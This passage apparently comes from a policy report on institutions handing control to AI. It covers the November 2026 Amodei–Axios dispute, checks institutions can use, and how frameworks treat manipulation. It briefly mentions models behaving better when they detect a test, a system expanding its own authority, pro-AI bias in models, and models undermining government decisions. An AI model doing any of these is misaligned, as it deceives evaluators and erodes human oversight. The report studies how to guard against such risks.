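The notes also include the argument that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, likewise holds that deferring to AI isn't a problem in itself. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice hasn't lost anything important. Deference becomes more dangerous when the patient can't change doctors, and a dependent institution would find it hard to check whether an AI system is aligned.

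Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies resist, and people who expect to lose their jobs or influence will organise long before they have lost everything. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power steadily. But people can also organise in favour of an AI, as the #keep4o campaigners did to keep a model in service.

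*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers people permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Temporary delegation and ordinary dependence don't meet this standard. The firm that would have to spend $70,000 to withdraw its purchasing system has a problem, but it has not permanently lost control.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control may go undetected until people have already given up their authority. Some critics conclude that the problem will develop slowly enough for people to deal with it as it appears, but they can do so only if someone notices it. The case for worldwide, irreversible disempowerment remains speculative, but a single ministry could lose real authority over its own decisions under much weaker assumptions.

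### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and on past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, for example, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The article also noted his view that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine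 human oversight.

Executives at rival companies had been arguing for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favours automating many tasks, but thinks companies may need to slow or stop automation where it threatens severe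 job losses or lets AI build its successors without enough supervision.

Amodei also criticised his rivals, saying they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. Axios stood by its article, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

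The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Axios reported support for handing over some decisions, and Amodei's remarks confirm that, but the phrase "surrendering human free will" goes well beyond what he said. Amodei was also speaking only for himself, so his answer doesn't settle what his employees think.

His distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a self-driving car but less clear inside an institution, where governing consists largely of tasks. Drafting one benefits rule is a task, but an AI system that drafted every rule, summarised every objection and reviewed the results would be close to running the benefits programme, even though nobody had decided that it should.

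Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect a handover of control to AI without wanting one. His essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026) gives his own views on how people can keep control of their institutions. In the lecture on which he based it, he said that people in the industry share "the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes one such person, an employee of a large AI company who said he would prefer something other than rule by a hopefully benevolent AI but saw no other option. Expecting a handover could help bring it about, since nobody pays to keep a trained human buyer if they are sure the firm will never need one.

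### Checks that institutions can use

An independent evaluation keeps an AI system from supplying the only evidence about itself. To make a difference, it has to catch a large enough share of unsafe systems, as the earlier calculation showed. It can also fail if the evaluators depend on the developer for access, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, or if the model behaves better when it detects a test. An evaluation before deployment can't measure dependence that develops afterwards. Measuring that requires examining the ministry or firm as well as the model, to find out whether staff could still do the work without the AI system.

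Using AI advisers from competing developers weakens any one system's control over what officials learn, and gives officials an alternative if they withdraw that system. How well this works depends on whether the advisers make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems each give bad advice on 10 decisions in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one decision in 100, so comparing them exposes nine of the first system's ten mistakes. But if six of each system's ten errors have a common cause, such as similar training data, both will be wrong on about six decisions in 100, and the comparison exposes only about four of the ten.

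Shared errors are a concern for advice about AI itself, because Trabelsi and colleagues found a pro-AI bias in every model they tested. Institutions could measure how often their advisers make the same errors, and have people who use different sources check the most important decisions.

Time limits counter routine acceptance, because access ends unless someone decides to renew it. In the purchasing example, a three-month limit would make the firm reconsider while going back was still easy. A deadline after two years would come too late to help. Renewal can also become a formality, particularly if the system writes the case for renewing. A time limit is credible only if the institution could manage without the system on the day access expires.

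Requiring human approval for any change to a system's own authority stops it from using the access it has to give itself more. The purchasing system could approve orders, but not raise its own spending limit. However, a system's real authority can grow even if its permissions stay the same, as it did when the manager became too busy to investigate more than 5 percent of decisions. Approval also does little if the approver relies on the system's own briefing, so the evidence should come from another source.

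Labelling AI-drafted advice could keep a minister from mistaking memos written with the same assistant for independent opinions. But if AI helps with every memo, she learns nothing from the labels. They might even make her more trusting, if she is like the people in the experiments who preferred an algorithm's advice. It would be more useful to note what the official asked, which sources the system searched and who checked the result. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This requirement would not cover most internal memos.

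Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly temporary, because the more value people give up by following a restriction, the stronger the incentive to get around it. That incentive is weaker for measures that sacrifice little, such as random checks, than for a rule that people must make every decision.

### How developers and regulators treat manipulation

Companies and regulators mostly approach the risk by assessing how a model can affect people's beliefs. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that identifies which capabilities call for extra precautions. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. It mainly addresses manipulation by people using a model, rather than by a model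 pursuing its own ends.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Gradual dependence fits these criteria poorly because it is hard to measure, is never instantaneous, and becomes impossible to remedy only at the end. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters came after OpenAI's decision, and they weaken any argument for excluding persuasion on the grounds that models aren't good enough at it.

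Anthropic's risk reports are more relevant here because they assess whether a model might have harmful aims of its own and could act on them unnoticed. The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 assessed several routes to catastrophe, including a model undermining decisions within major governments. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on judging a model's aims, and METR's reviewers were not convinced that Anthropic could rule out misalignment.

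The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", which would include the officials in this report's examples. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act itself requires these developers to assess and reduce such risks. OpenAI signed, so it has committed to assessing manipulation in Europe even though it no longer tracks persuasion under its own framework.

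All four policies apply to the developer, which can test a model but can't easily see how much a particular customer depends on it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act applies to the customer instead. Since January 2025, it has required banks and other financial firms to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support their critical functions. A bank that uses an outside AI system for such a function has to plan how it would leave the supplier without disrupting its business. Most firms and ministries that use AI agents have no equivalent duty.
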